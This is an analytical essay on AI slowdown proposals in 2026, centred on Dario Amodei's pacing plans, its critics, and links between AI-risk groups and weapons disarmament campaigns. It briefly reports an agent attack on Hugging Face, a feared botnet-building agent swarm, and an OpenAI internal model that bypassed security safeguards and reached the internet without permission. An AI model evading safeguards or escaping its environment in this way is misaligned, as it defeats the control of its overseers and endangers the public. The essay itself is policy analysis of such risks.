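Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, in a personal capacity. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic and publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk responded to the essay with "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down.

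Amodei cited the onset of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face as his two reasons for slowing down. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the problem extended beyond OpenAI, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own.

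Amodei also explained why he had not wanted to slow down before. When the Future of Life Institute proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in instructive ways, so researchers could make good use of extra time. This is a reasonable point about laboratory work, but a halt advocate could answer that three more years would also have helped governments set up inspections and negotiate, neither of which requires a dangerous model.

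His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as the evaluation group METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how it trains its models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
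2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, so they need their governments' support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

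A company can take the first step without giving up much of its lead, and the evaluators would make later promises easier to believe. Coordination among democracies would do more to slow AI down, but Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, since otherwise those projects could pull ahead. He agreed with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". He was probably referring to an interview a few days earlier, in which Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*).

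Amodei feared a Chinese lead for two reasons. He argued that Chinese projects would run the risks of losing control that American companies were "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The claim about careful prevention is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, which he wrote largely because American companies had failed to prevent a loss-of-control incident.

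Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead consists of. A country can be ahead on model benchmarks but behind in robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in factories and hospitals. Drones, for example, need minerals, energy and assembly lines as well as software. This matters because Amodei's rule ties the size of the slowdown to the size of the lead. If the United States is nine months ahead in models but behind in drone production, it is unclear how much the rule would allow the country to slow down.

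In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres in other countries. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the hostile reply. Amodei might not have been surprised, since he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China" (quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz, 2026). Someone who favours keeping a lead would say, as Aschenbrenner did, that China will negotiate seriously only when it cannot win. But China could as easily conclude that the offer of cooperation is a way of keeping it behind. Some cooperation happened anyway, and by November the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this, though a hotline is a much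 smaller concession for either country than a limit on its AI development.

### The November sequel

On 30 November Amodei followed the plan with an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing frontier AI development more generally. He wanted the federal rules to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas.

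Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Normally the new model would start work on its successor at once, and each generation would shorten the time to the next. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is loose, because the company can continue its research with the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that this leaves a delay of about four months, well short of the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain.

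Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and said it might lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Anthropic had listed its shares that month. It had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. Amodei said that the delay had freed staff for security and monitoring, and that they had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. This is evidence that a company can use extra time productively, although the number of security problems fixed does not measure progress toward controlling a superintelligence.

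OpenAI's leaders took a similar position on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

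Amodei nevertheless called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Taken at face value, this promise implies that he and MIRI disagree mainly about safety rather than China, since MIRI already believes that nobody can build superintelligence safely with present methods. Amodei did not specify what evidence would persuade him.

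A week later, in December, Amodei took a more conditional position. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause if it were verifiable, global and included China, but that he warned against the United States delaying alone. His company had said something similar in June. Such a pause would address his fear of authoritarian states, but it would still postpone the benefits of AI, which he had given as another reason against pausing. Presumably he thinks that delay would be acceptable if every country paused.

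### What changed and what did not

| Date | Amodei on slowing down | Amodei on China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Democracies should scale up quickly | Withhold chips, isolate rivals, then offer them a share of the benefits |
| January 2026 | Substantial slowing is untenable; slight moderation is possible | Withhold chips to gain a buffer |
| September 2026 | Companies must slow down, by no more than the lead | Withhold chips and attempt coordination |
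| November 2026 | A waiting period in law, but no pause | Keep export controls and pursue coordination on safety |
| December 2026 | A pause only as a verifiable global freeze | China must be part of the freeze |

Amodei's view of how fast AI should be developed has changed much more than his view of China. In ten months he went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to asking for laws that would impose one, and his company accepted some delay before any law required it. He wanted to withhold chips from China in 2024 and still wanted to in November 2026, and he has never proposed that democracies slow down by more than their lead. He has, however, become actively interested in negotiating with Beijing about safety before the contest is over.

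The reasoning of January 2026 already allowed for most of this change. If a lead provides time for safety work, someone who comes to think that the danger is nearer should want to use more of that time. Amodei could therefore call for a slowdown without giving up the lead strategy. He would abandon it only if he asked the United States to slow down so much that China could overtake it, as the AI Futures Project is prepared to do for a time. His call for a slowdown has not ended distrust of him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but not a leading role for the head of the company that is winning.

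### The hawks' objection

People who worry more about China than about uncontrollable AI think even this much slowing is a mistake. Leavy (2026) makes this complaint in a September article titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and sides with Trump, who had been posting on social media about the need to win. In June, David Feith, a former national security official, told the Senate Banking Committee that America "must win the AI race with China" and that export controls were important to preserving its advantages (Feith (2026)). He also said that Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had underscored both the risks and the opportunities.

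The hawks have a serious argument about uncertainty. An American slowdown would certainly lose time, but it might not make AI safer, and China might not show restraint in return. Nobody in Washington knows exactly how far ahead the United States is, because companies in both countries keep some of their best work secret. If officials believe the lead is nine months when it is three, a six-month slowdown would put China ahead, and they may not find out until afterwards.

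Amodei's answer, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills before Congress for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. *America First*, a newsletter post, goes further. It starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could pace AI progress by itself. If the claim is right, the country has more time than the hawks admit. If it is wrong, a short waiting period is still easier to reverse than a long pause, because companies could shorten it when they saw China catching up.

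Going faster is dangerous even for someone who cares only about national power. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. An American system that escaped control would also be no use against China. The hawks can reply that China might exploit a slowdown, and there is no reliable estimate of how likely any of these outcomes is. Feith and Amodei can therefore support the same export controls but disagree about how to use the time gained. Feith would use it to extend the lead, while Amodei would use some of it to make the systems safe.

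## What humanitarian disarmament groups want

Humanitarian disarmament groups focus on the people a weapon kills or maims, and they object to the weapon whichever country owns it. This puts them at odds with strategists such as Feith and Amodei, who both think an American lead is worth having. The groups' relationship to halt advocates is less obvious, because most of their campaigns have been against weapons that had already hurt people.

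### Starting with the victims

The lawyer Bonnie Docherty (2010) sorts modern weapons treaties by purpose in *Ending Civilian Suffering*. She was then a researcher at Human Rights Watch and had been deeply involved in the talks on cluster munitions.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention abolishes an entire class of weapon, but Docherty calls it a security treaty. By the time governments negotiated it, the major military powers had alternatives that depended less on the weather, and they feared that chemical weapons would spread to other countries. The 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a hybrid, since its members openly try to balance military and humanitarian considerations. The first treaty with a mainly humanitarian purpose was the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Its preamble begins with the mines that "kill or maim hundreds of people every week", most of them civilians.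 A treaty on cluster munitions followed in 2008.

Both later treaties ban the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of a weapon outright. They also require states to clear unexploded munitions, help victims, and cooperate so that poorer members can comply.

The demand for an outright ban is the radical part of these groups' position. In 1868 the St Petersburg Declaration prohibited small explosive bullets because they caused needless suffering and governments did not think them militarily necessary. By that reasoning, an army could defend a cruel weapon by showing a military need for it. Major powers used this defence in the 1990s, when CCW members tried to tighten the rules on landmines. Forty states endorsed a complete ban, but CCW decisions require consensus, and the powers that claimed to need mines blocked it. Dissatisfied states then went outside the CCW and wrote a treaty that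 makes no exception for militarily useful mines.

Leaving also let small states help shape the text without a great power's permission, and campaigners took part in the negotiations. Docherty's later chapter, *Completing the Package*, describes humanitarian disarmament as "people-centred in its purpose, process, and provisions", and she now counts the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, as part of it. Members of that treaty have heard testimony from survivors of nuclear attacks and tests. At its first review conference, in December 2026, a Finnish neurologist spoke for the physicians' group IPPNW (2026). The conference agreed to set up a mechanism for helping victims but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). This approach gives survivors and doctors a role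 that other arms negotiations do not, partly because they can speak with authority about harm without knowing anything about missile numbers.

Docherty admits that her types of treaty sometimes overlap, but by her test MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence is a security treaty, like the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's preamble mentions "the sake of all mankind", which she regards as concern for humanity in the abstract, without attention to individual victims. The fear of extinction is abstract in the same way, because everyone is a potential victim and there are no victims yet who can testify.

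### How strategists reason about the same weapons

Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) says the most widely used definition of arms control comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Their 1961 book presented arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. Enemies share some interests. Neither may want a war, both would like their competition to be less expensive and less risky, and both would prefer any war to be limited. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Schelling had argued that the word "disarmament" was too confining. He wanted strategists to explore "military collaboration with potential enemies", whether or not it reduced the number of weapons.

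Suppose two rival countries each keep 100 missiles in places the other can see and hit. In a crisis, whichever fires first might destroy most of the other's missiles, so both have a reason to fire early. If they move the missiles to submarines that nobody can find, striking first gains them little. A strategist would call this an improvement, even though neither country has given up any warheads. The same strategist might oppose cutting each side to ten exposed missiles, because a surprise attack would then have fewer targets to destroy.

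A humanitarian campaigner would point out that the submarines can still destroy cities. They make war less likely only as long as commanders stay calm and warning systems work. If either fails, the missiles can kill as many people as before. The strategist could answer that the campaigner has no plan for the years before nuclear weapons are abolished. The two can still support some of the same measures, since Schelling and Halperin also wanted to limit the violence of war, but only the strategist can regard a stable standoff as success.

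Schelling's reasoning also gives little support to seeking overwhelming superiority, because a country able to disarm its rival in a single strike invites the kind of pre-emptive attack that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned of.

### ICAN's case against deterrence

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work towards the nuclear ban treaty. The treaty forbids both possessing nuclear weapons and threatening to use them, so it outlaws nuclear deterrence.

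A 2024 version of ICAN's *FAQs* says that deterrence "doesn't work". ICAN argues that it requires leaders to act rationally and predictably and to read one another correctly, which people often fail to do in war. The threat must also be credible, so nuclear-armed states keep weapons ready to launch, which makes their use more likely. ICAN adds that nuclear weapons did not prevent the many wars since 1945, including some attacks on nuclear-armed countries, and are useless against terrorism or climate change.

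The argument from past wars is weaker than it looks, because few defenders of deterrence think that nuclear weapons prevent every war. They credit the weapons with preventing a full-scale war between nuclear powers, and none has happened. ICAN attributes this entirely to luck, but neither side can prove its explanation because there is only one history to examine. In *UN nuclear ban treaty countries strongly condemn the doctrine of nuclear deterrence*, ICAN calls deterrence "an unproven gamble", which is easier to defend than the claim that it does not work.

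Ukraine is the hardest case for ICAN because it transferred the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, which later invaded. ICAN replies that Ukraine never controlled those weapons and might not have been able to take control of them, and that there is little convincing evidence that nuclear weapons reliably prevent conflict. The point about control is good. But doubt about whether the weapons would have protected Ukraine is not evidence that they would have failed, and a government next to a hostile nuclear power may want a better chance of avoiding invasion.

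ICAN also has a moral objection to deterrence, which would apply even if deterrence worked. Its executive director, Melissa Parke, calls deterrence unacceptable because it rests on a threat to fight a war that would kill millions of people outright and perhaps billions through nuclear winter and famine. A defender of deterrence would reply that the threat kills no one unless it is carried out, and that withdrawing it might lead to the war. Better evidence about near misses would help with the factual dispute but would not settle the moral one.

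ICAN therefore opposes arms races. If nuclear weapons do not make their owners safe, having more or better ones than a rival cannot do so either, and the money could have helped people. ICAN's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion* reports that nine countries spent 19% more on nuclear weapons in 2025 than the year before, and that the United States spent more than the other eight combined. ICAN estimates that one day of this spending could lift 2 million people out of food insecurity, though governments that cut a weapons budget might not spend the savings on food. According to *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, by the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026), the declaration from the December 2026 review conference also includes growing reliance on nuclear weapons and the modernisation of arsenals among the developments it calls alarming.

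To the question of why one country should disarm while others stay armed, ICAN answers that nuclear weapons make countries less safe and that most of the world has already renounced them. This is a bolder position than PauseAI's call for a mutual halt. However, many of the countries that renounced nuclear weapons never had any, so their example does not show what would happen to a nuclear power that disarmed while its rival stayed armed.

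ICAN faces objections much like those raised against an AI treaty. Its *Let's Be Realists* (2020) disputes the claims that the genie is out of the bottle, that disarmament would work only in democracies, and that nobody could ever know whether a country had eliminated its weapons. The lead strategists doubt a halt to frontier AI for similar reasons.

Some campaigners go further than ICAN's official arguments. Ray Acheson directs the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and sat on ICAN's steering group until 2024. According to the biography attached to Acheson's *Disarming deterrence and abolishing nuclear weapons*, Acheson promotes "feminist, queer, and anti-imperialist approaches" to ending war. Someone with that outlook is unlikely to join a coalition whose purpose is to keep America ahead.

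### Which autonomous weapons Stop Killer Robots would ban

Stop Killer Robots began in 2012 and now has more than 300 member organisations, according to its *About Us* page. It applies the humanitarian approach to weapons that are only now spreading. By August 2026, the campaign was citing Ukraine as a place where armies were deploying them (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026).

Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* counts a weapon as autonomous if, for some period after activation, sensor processing rather than a person determines exactly what it hits, where and when. The definition does not require AI. It would include both a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles and a drone that hunts for soldiers.

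Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that treats these weapons differently:

| Kind of autonomous weapon | Proposed rule | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| One that does not allow meaningful human control | Prohibited | A drone that can change its type of target mid-mission without approval, or whose operator cannot limit where or how long it flies |
| One that targets people | Prohibited, even under human control | A sentry gun that fires at anyone it detects near a fence |
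| Any other | Allowed, under rules that keep it under meaningful human control | A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles |

Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) gives the fullest account of "meaningful human control". In this account, a person must be able to make a moral and legal judgement about the effects of an attack, and must bear responsibility for them. To make that judgement, the user needs to understand well enough how the system works and how it will behave where it is used. The system must be predictable and reliable, and the user must be able to limit where and for how long it operates. After an attack, the user should be able to explain what the system did.

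The standard does not require the user to approve every shot. A captain who switches on a missile defence system for an hour, in a stretch of sea that no airliner crosses, might well meet it. If the captain left the same system running for a week near a busy airport, it would be hard to argue that anyone could foresee the effects.

Stop Killer Robots thinks human control is not enough when a weapon's target is a person, because of what it calls "digital dehumanisation". Its *Digital Dehumanisation* defines this as a process that reduces people to data and then uses the data for decisions or actions that harm them. The term also covers welfare and policing software. In a weapon, software might match a sensor's reading of body heat or a face to a pattern and trigger force. The campaign considers this an affront to the dignity of soldiers as well as civilians, and expects software trained on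 biased data to do most harm to groups that already suffer discrimination.

The draft text that CCW members have been discussing lacks this second ban. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing law, and asked states to add a ban on systems that target people. The ban was still missing in August, but Stop Killer Robots urged governments to negotiate from the draft and address the omission during the talks. It counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and more than 70 willing to start from the draft.

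The campaign also became more flexible about where to negotiate. In 2024 it had given up on the CCW because some members did not want a treaty. Two years later it asked CCW members for a mandate to negotiate, while insisting that starting mattered more than the forum. Starting with a draft that omits the ban, the campaign's most distinctive demand, is a reasonable compromise if the ban can be added later, but the final text may well omit it too.

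### Whether autonomous weapons could spare civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may shoot at once. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until it has identified the figure, and it does not take revenge for a dead friend. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argues that the law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish civilians from fighters, and that a ban adopted in advance might rule out weapons that would have reduced civilian deaths.

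Stop Killer Robots' policy would allow some systems that protect people, such as defenses that shoot down missiles. For weapons that target people, the campaign objects to the process itself, so more accurate sensors would not resolve the objection. It also argues that existing law is not enough, because states need clear rules about which systems are unacceptable and who is responsible for an unlawful attack.

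The dignity argument is consistent, but if a machine killed half as many bystanders as soldiers do in the same circumstances, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. A movement that starts from civilian suffering ought to find that uncomfortable. Critics can also ask what is dignified about being killed by an artillery shell. The campaigners' best answer is that a person is responsible for the shell, because that person chose to fire it, could have chosen otherwise, and can be put on trial. This is persuasive against a weapon whose behaviour nobody could foresee, but less so when a commander understands the weapon well and chooses to send it, because the commander can then stand trial too.

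Arkin's argument is about what a good machine could do for an army that wants to spare civilians, but armies may use the technology to attack faster instead. Stop Killer Robots' 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* on military AI cites reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used software to suggest human targets, and that people approved large numbers of its suggestions after minimal checks. The campaign acknowledges that these systems are not autonomous weapons, and the reports do not compare them with what soldiers would have done unaided. Still, the reports suggest that a tool for choosing targets can increase the number of strikes without making each one more careful.

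Schmitt would judge a weapon mainly by whether an army can use it lawfully. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban some weapons in advance, even if some armies would use them carefully, much as the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits even minefields that soldiers have mapped and fenced. Anyone who thinks the treaty was right to make no exception for careful users accepts the form of the campaign's argument, but they might still doubt that autonomous weapons will be as harmful as mines.

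### General-purpose AI and superintelligence

Stop Killer Robots now addresses more of the AI industry's activities. In the *Annual Report 2025*, its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, says the campaign has extended its work from autonomous weapons to AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and the automation of harm by armed actors. She also introduces a "pipeline of harm" that starts when someone collects personal data without informed consent and ends when an algorithm uses such data to target a person. The campaign does not claim expertise in every stage, but it wants to connect the debates about civilian and military AI, which are usually separate.

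Stop Killer Robots' *Emerging tech and AI* argues that with civilian technology, "just because we can build something, it doesn't mean we should". Advocates of a halt could say the same, but the examples here are smart homes, targeted advertising and police robot dogs. The complaint is that machines sort people as if they were code, which is different from the fear of losing control over a system more capable than its makers.

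In its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, Stop Killer Robots warns that armed forces racing for an advantage will push the pace of fighting "beyond human cognition", which could cause unwanted escalation and make governments readier to use force. The submission does not mention superintelligence or propose a pause in developing frontier AI, but the UN had asked about military uses of AI, so the omission does not show that the campaign opposes a pause. The campaign's proposed remedy is law on the use of force. When governments met in 2026 for REAIM, a summit on responsible military AI, Stop Killer Robots (2026) again asked for legally binding rules, which the outcome documents of earlier summits had not contained.

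Both movements talk about human control, but they mean different things by it. MIRI fears a system that pursues its own goals and that nobody can stop. Stop Killer Robots wants a specific person to understand each attack and be accountable for it. A drone that does what its operators intend and targets soldiers by their body heat is under control in MIRI's sense, but the campaign's proposed treaty would forbid it. The treaty would not cover an uncontrollable research system in a data centre, which is what MIRI fears most, unless somebody connected it to a weapon.

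The two concerns overlap when an army uses a frontier model to choose a weapon's targets. If MIRI is right that even the engineers who train such a model do not understand it, the weapon would probably fail the campaign's test of meaningful human control, however well it had performed in trials.

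## Who has worked with disarmament groups

MIRI and Stop Killer Robots would both have reason to object if an army let a frontier model choose its targets. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has been acting on this shared concern since 2015. Because FLI also wants to stop the race to superintelligence, its record is the best evidence that advocates of a halt are natural partners for disarmament campaigners.

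The strength of the evidence depends on the kind of tie. A grant, a shared employee or a seat on a governing committee takes money or effort and tends to last. A joint event takes weeks of work and puts both partners' reputations at risk. Open letters and shared language are weaker evidence, because people can sign a letter in a minute and two groups can use the same phrases without ever having met.

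### FLI's campaign against autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took up autonomous weapons eight years before it asked for a pause in frontier AI. In the summer of 2015, it published an open letter in favour of a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By its own count, nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers supported the letter. That summer FLI also chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million for work on AI safety, according to its newsletter (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, provided the money.

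One of those grants went to Heather Roff, a professor at the University of Denver, for a project with Article 36, a disarmament group that works on the law and policy of weapons. According to Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control*, the project aimed to develop the concept of meaningful human control, on which Stop Killer Robots now bases the treaty it wants. The project was to produce a database of semi-autonomous weapons, and Article 36 was to take the results to diplomats (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

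Article 36, which FLI once funded, is one of the nine organisations on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots. That is a stronger tie than any joint letter, but the grant is eleven years old and paid for work on an idea, not for the campaign. No organisation on the steering committee comes from the AI safety community. Most are human rights or disarmament groups, such as Amnesty International and Mines Action Canada. The wider coalition includes some AI specialists. Stop Killer Robots' *Member organisations* lists the Slovenian Artificial Intelligence Society and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, but these are bodies of AI researchers, who do not necessarily worry about superintelligence.

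FLI also tried to reach the public by helping to produce *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about small armed drones. In the scene Gizmodo describes, an unknown attacker uses facial recognition to find and kill thousands of university students who had shared a video exposing corruption. Landmine campaigners could introduce politicians to survivors, but FLI had to hire actors because the weapon in its film did not yet exist. Viewers could learn what such a weapon might do, but not how likely anyone was to build it.

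In 2018 about 240 organisations and nearly 3,100 individuals signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, promising to take no part in developing such weapons. The signatories include Article 36 and the New Zealand branch of Stop Killer Robots. The United Nations Association in Britain (UNA-UK), a member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, also signed the pledge and reprinted it for its supporters. Max Tegmark announced the pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm, where he said that society should "stigmatize" the abuse of AI. Stop Killer Robots likewise describes part of its work as "building stigma", which the landmine campaigners also aimed to do.

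Tegmark's reasons only partly matched the campaigners'. The Future of Life Institute (2018) quotes him as calling AI weapons "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons". Disgust is a reason to reject a weapon no matter who owns it. Someone who objects that a weapon is destabilising is thinking like Schelling, and might accept a stabilising weapon that kills just as horribly.

FLI has also paid for strategic expertise. In September 2024 it gave the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, $1.5 million for 18 months of work on how AI affects nuclear deterrence, biological engineering, cyber security and autonomous weapons. The grant was meant to bring security and technology experts together and inform policy, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). Stop Killer Robots gave its own members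 less than a sixth of that sum, $232,280, in small grants between June 2024 and March 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). So FLI has spent heavily on people who study deterrence, a doctrine that ICAN wants to outlaw.

### New York and Geneva in 2026

By 2026 FLI had a head of military AI governance, Anna Hehir, and was organising events with governments. On 23 September, while leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly, it cosponsored a forum at Nigeria House with Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. The other cosponsors were the UN Human Rights Office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. In an earlier joint open letter, FLI and The Elders had asked governments to take existential threats seriously.

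The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty at the CCW conference in November. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, added that the rules should also assure states that restraint will not harm their legitimate security interests. Stop Killer Robots was not a cosponsor, but it has its own partnership with Austria, which has included advocacy for a conference in Vienna in April 2024 that 144 states attended. Austria is therefore an important government ally of both organisations, whether or not they plan together.

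At the forum, Hehir said that states had already agreed on a draft text by consensus. This was true, but it was a generous description of the text, an expert group's report from earlier that month. Løvold (2026) called the report "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described it as a floor to build on.

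When the November conference ended without a commitment to negotiate binding rules, FLI and the campaigners reacted similarly. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement" and implored frustrated states to take the issue elsewhere. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delay put "civilians and humanity at risk". Anyone who wanted a treaty would probably have been disappointed, so their similar reactions are weak evidence that they cooperated. Tegmark also claimed that slaughterbots "are killing innocent civilians". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) was more cautious, reporting activists' view that armies had used drones that can strike independently in a few conflict zones, but not widely.

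FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also belongs to FLI, had already told Computer Weekly that the CCW was highly unlikely to produce binding measures. Aguirre wanted states to negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto.

Three days before the November statement, FLI had published another, in which prominent figures condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race" to recursive self-improvement. FLI campaigns on both weapons and frontier AI, but it keeps the two campaigns separate. FLI did not mention superintelligence in its account of the New York forum, nor did Tegmark in his statement on the Geneva talks. The Red Cross committee and the Austrian government have joined FLI in asking for a treaty on weapons, but this does not show that they support a halt to frontier AI.

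### Aguirre's argument for working on weapons

Some people who shared FLI's fears did not approve of its weapons campaign. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good, and they have financed much AI safety research. Bogosian, writing for them, argued that they should put no effort into a ban. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk*, Aguirre (2020) tried to change such readers' minds with three reasons, none of which depends on digital dehumanisation.

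Aguirre's main reason was that agreeing on limits to autonomous weapons would give the major powers institutions and experience they could use again when the stakes were higher. States have an incentive to race for both autonomous weapons and human-level AI. In both cases armies are involved, secrecy is likely, and engineers cannot fully predict what their systems will do. The systems are dangerous at first because they are incompetent, and later because they are competent. Aguirre doubted that bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, would provide the same institutions and experience, because the OECD's work on AI leaves out military matters. Autonomous weapons were unpopular and had few lobbyists, so he thought they offered the easiest available "win" in coordination between military powers.

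The second reason was mass killing. Aguirre supposed that a factory could make small armed drones for $100 each. If half of them failed, each death would cost $200, which he doubled to $400 to allow for delivery. At that price, an attacker could kill 100,000 people for $40 million, without the army needed to kill that many with guns. The drones might all fit in one shipping container. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they would leave buildings standing, and an attacker could choose victims by ethnicity or uniform. Aguirre thought these differences would make people more willing to use them.

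The third was escalation. Machines that react to one another faster than people can intervene might turn an incident into a war, and a war between great powers might become nuclear. Aguirre compared this danger with the lives of soldiers whom machines would replace. Suppose a war fought by people kills N soldiers and has a probability p of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. The expected number of deaths is N + pM. If machines do the fighting, the soldiers live but the probability changes to q, so the expected number is qM. Using machines costs more lives than it saves if

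(q − p)M > N, or q − p > N/M.

With 40,000 soldiers and 4 billion victims of a nuclear war, N/M is one in 100,000. Aguirre's formula for the difference leaves out the soldiers whom the machines save, but his conclusion still holds after correcting for this if the machines raise the risk of nuclear war by more than N/M. But nobody can measure a change that small, or even tell whether the risk would rise or fall. In the discussion that followed, a critic suggested that incidents might escalate less often if fewer people died in them. If machines lowered the risk by one in 100,000, the same arithmetic would be an argument for building them.

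The same critic attacked the other two reasons. The critic argued that cheap drones have a short range, that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and that the rest would take cover once the alarm spread. Aguirre replied that this assumed slow progress in drones and a willingness to protect every possible target. As for the value of a ban as practice, the critic said that the AI safety community should want to prepare for the responsible development of human-level AI, whereas banning autonomous weapons would be practice for banning AI. Aguirre replied that nothing useful would be lost, because armies could still learn from defensive and non-lethal systems.

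This exchange partly explains why a halt advocate would find the weapons campaign more attractive than a lead strategist would. A treaty against killer robots would be practice for the treaty against superintelligence that halt advocates hope for. Lead strategists hope that a careful democracy will build superintelligence first, so to them the weapons treaty is practice for the wrong strategy, and it may also take a useful weapon away from that democracy. The critic made a similar point, arguing that giving up a weapon unilaterally can do net harm by weakening one's own side. Aguirre answered, in words ICAN could have used, that if something is wrong, "we should be willing to not do it even if others do it", though he much preferred an agreement.

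Aguirre expected little organised opposition, whereas the critic predicted that resistance would grow as the weapons became more useful in battle. The critic was right on this point, as both Russia and the United States were resisting binding rules by 2026. This attempt to practise on what may be an easy case has not gone well.

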